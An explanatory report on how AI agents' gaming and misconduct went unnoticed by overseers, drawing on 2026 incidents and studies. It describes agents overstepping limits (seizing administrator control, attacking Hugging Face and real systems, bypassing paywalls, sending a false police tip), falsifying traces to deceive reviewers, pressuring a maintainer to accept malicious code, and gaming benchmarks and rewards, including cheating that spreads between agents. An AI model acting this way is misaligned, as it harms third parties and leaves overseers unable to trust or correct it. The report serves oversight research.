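For more than two months, OpenAI's agents exploited an internal company system for managing software. The agents first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026, according to Rogero, who cites a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI removed the agents' administrator access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate through the same system.

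Little is public about this first episode, including how much it raised the agents' scores. The second is much better documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation.

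ExploitGym accidentally included some impossible tasks, because it is hard to determine whether a given weakness can be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another by creating folders in the system that supplied their software. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

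Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't use this method because they expected the scorer to read their traces and check how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so a calculated flag would have passed. An overseer who looked only at the scores would have taken it for an ordinary success unless they knew the task was impossible.

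The agents expected someone to read their traces, so they also tried to falsify them. They found a way to make a trace show one command while another ran. METR found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the traces it evaluated, all on a small scale. Displays such as VibeTrace, which draw on recorded actions instead of the agent's summary, are therefore reliable only if the agent can't change the record.

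The agents' reasoning was candid, and one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Anyone who read that trace would have known something was wrong, but not how large the operation was. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that 9 had received work from this agent, directly or through others. A reviewer who read only one of those nine might have seen an agent doing an odd task without learning its purpose.

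Even the later investigators could not read everything. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI with the messages and about 1,300 very long traces. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that nothing important was removed without a note in the text.

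### Actions on real websites

In the summer of 2026, unusual network traffic revealed another incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was running a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its general monitoring picked up the traffic, but it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI then found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten runs were by Claude Mythos 5, which had made 43 attempts.

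In one run, the agent invented online identities and pressured a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, rejected the code, so ordinary review worked in this case.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that such agents are "going rogue". She told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI had also written some prompts incorrectly. But a bad prompt doesn't fully explain why, in some runs, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

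In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour on real websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

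The sensitive form that drew the most attention belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police website marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

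A police officer who read the message would have seen a vague but believable tip from a stranger. A reviewer at Anthropic with the trace and the web page could have spotted the fabrication immediately, but only by opening that run.

The false tip was probably not gaming. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The agent did roughly what its task described, and there is no sign it was exploiting a score. The workarounds are clearer violations because they bypassed a restriction. But an agent that gets past a paywall to fetch the data its user asked for may still serve the user's goal, while breaking a rule that matters to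 someone else.

### A search that missed a set of runs

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 traces from runs that might have had internet access. An AI agent had searched for the relevant traces but missed a set of them. In August, while gathering traces to share with METR, Anthropic came across that set and found a fourth incident, from January.

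Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million traces. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million traces, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity.

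These incidents are weak examples of gaming. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the instructions, it attacked the wrong target by mistake. But gaming could go unnoticed in the same way, because a reviewer can't find it in a trace that the search leaves out.

### The reward for goblins

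Sometimes gaming goes unnoticed because each output looks fine on its own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A "little goblin" in one reply seemed harmless or even charming.

OpenAI first noticed GPT-5.1's frequent use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. Staff were checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked them to include it. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's release. The increase didn't look alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until months later.

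Someone reading individual replies would have had little chance of noticing the rise. Suppose one reply in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before the release and 2.75 in 1,000 did afterwards. A person who read 100 replies would have a 90% chance of seeing no goblins with the old model and a 76% chance with the new one.

OpenAI found the explanation by comparing groups of replies, as Hodoscope does with agents' actions. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in the rest. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

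The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the models' outputs as training examples. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

This is gaming in the loose sense that the score rose without the improvement OpenAI wanted. The case is mild because mentioning a goblin can be playful and nobody was misled. If a reward favoured unjustified confidence, that habit could spread in the same way and would be much harder to recognise, because no single word would identify it.

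### Solutions that agents looked up

An agent's score barely shows whether it retrieved a known fix, but its trace makes this easy to see. In a June 2026 audit, Cursor attributed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro to such retrieval. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent found the published fix online in 57% of all runs. In 9%, it searched the project's history for a later version that contained the fix. The makers of the related SWE-bench test had already removed later history from their files, but Cursor was using copies made before that change.

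Cursor tested the audit's conclusion by removing the project history and blocking most internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes were retrieved, as the audit found, it passed about 55 of every 100 tasks by looking up the answer. Its score fell by only 14 points without access to the answers, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those 55 tasks itself. A trace can show that an agent looked up an answer, but you need a second run without access to find out whether it could have solved the task itself.

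A similar loophole at the AI company Poolside raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20% over one weekend of training, putting it ahead of much larger models. As Adams, Patankar and Martin describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, staff suspected reward hacking on Monday morning because other tests showed no such gain. They soon traced the jump to project history left in the task files. At Cursor, a high score for a leading model was much less surprising.

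Jain accepts that looking things up isn't always gaming. Some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses all the resources around a real project, so open access is part of the task. But a few of the cases are harder to defend. In one, an agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote into its code the exact error message that the tests checked for.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

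The agents at OpenAI learned tricks from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how readily this happens, reporting 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, in which one visible test is wrong, and their instructions explicitly prohibited writing code to suit that test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. A program flagged suspected cheating and AI models confirmed it, so the results don't measure what people would notice.

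Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The rates below come from several experiments with that model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always as rejected | 34% |

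The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

The 34% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of these agents would have cheated anyway. In another experiment, 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated with an empty record, but 30 of 68 (44%) cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid's networks of 256 agents provide stronger evidence. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating can therefore spread by example alone, and it spreads much more when the example is marked as accepted.

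An agent that sees a teammate cheat may take it as permission and also learn from it how to pass. Labels change only the permission, which would explain why rejecting a cheat reduces copying without ending it.

The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

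An overseer who reviews one run at a time may miss the cause of the gaming, because it may lie in another run. The trace may show that the agent opened a shared file, but the reviewer also has to open that file to learn where the idea came from. Searching for copied code may not help, because the agents that cheated in Vaid's first experiment all wrote their own versions.

Testing agents one at a time can also underestimate how often they cheat. A model that cheats in 7% of runs when working alone may cheat in nearly all runs after seeing a cheat accepted.

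Sampling also needs more care when agents work in teams, because cheating may be concentrated in one team. Suppose 100 agents work in ten teams of ten, and all the agents in only one team cheat. An overseer who reads every run from one randomly chosen team has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they read one run from each team, they are certain to find a case, but it will look isolated until they read the rest of that team's runs.

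Other agents can still see a gamed run after it is rejected. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unmarked, but 82% cheated if it marked the cheat as accepted.

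Handing the work to a new agent may also reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Why these cases escaped notice

The cases escaped notice for different reasons, and each would have needed different evidence to expose it.

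| Cause | Case | Evidence that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Out of view | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an internal system for over two months | Activity logs from that system, stored where agents can't edit them |
| Beyond the reviewer's knowledge | Agents could calculate correct flags for impossible ExploitGym tasks | An expert's worked solution to each task, or a finding that none exists |
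| Hidden by volume | Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident | A search of every trace for signs of internet access |
| Visible only across many runs | OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often | Word counts compared across models and personality settings |
| Not agreed to be gaming | Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved known fixes in Cursor's audit | A rule, written before the test, on what agents may look up |

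The ExploitGym agents refrained from using the flags they had calculated, so that case shows only what a reviewer could have missed without knowing that a task was impossible. CAISI's run with the flooded server did pass, and recognising the trick there took similar knowledge.

Closer reading helps most when the evidence is already in the trace and the reviewer can understand it. It would have exposed the false police tip but not explained the goblins, because no single reply contained the pattern. A reviewer also can't rely on a trace that the agent has altered. OpenAI's crash and AISI's network traffic were useful because they came from outside the traces, but overseers can't count on a crash, since an agent that causes no disruption won't trigger one.

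Gaming can also go unnoticed for more than one reason. The ExploitGym message board was not part of the work that agents submitted. Agents also discussed it openly in their traces, but the large number of runs made it harder to notice there.

Overseers sometimes disagree about what counts as gaming, as with Cursor's retrieved fixes. By writing down a rule, an overseer can at least let both the agent and the reviewer know what they intend, as long as the rule covers the situation. Anthropic's instructions for the web-page test listed forbidden actions, but nobody had thought to include forms.
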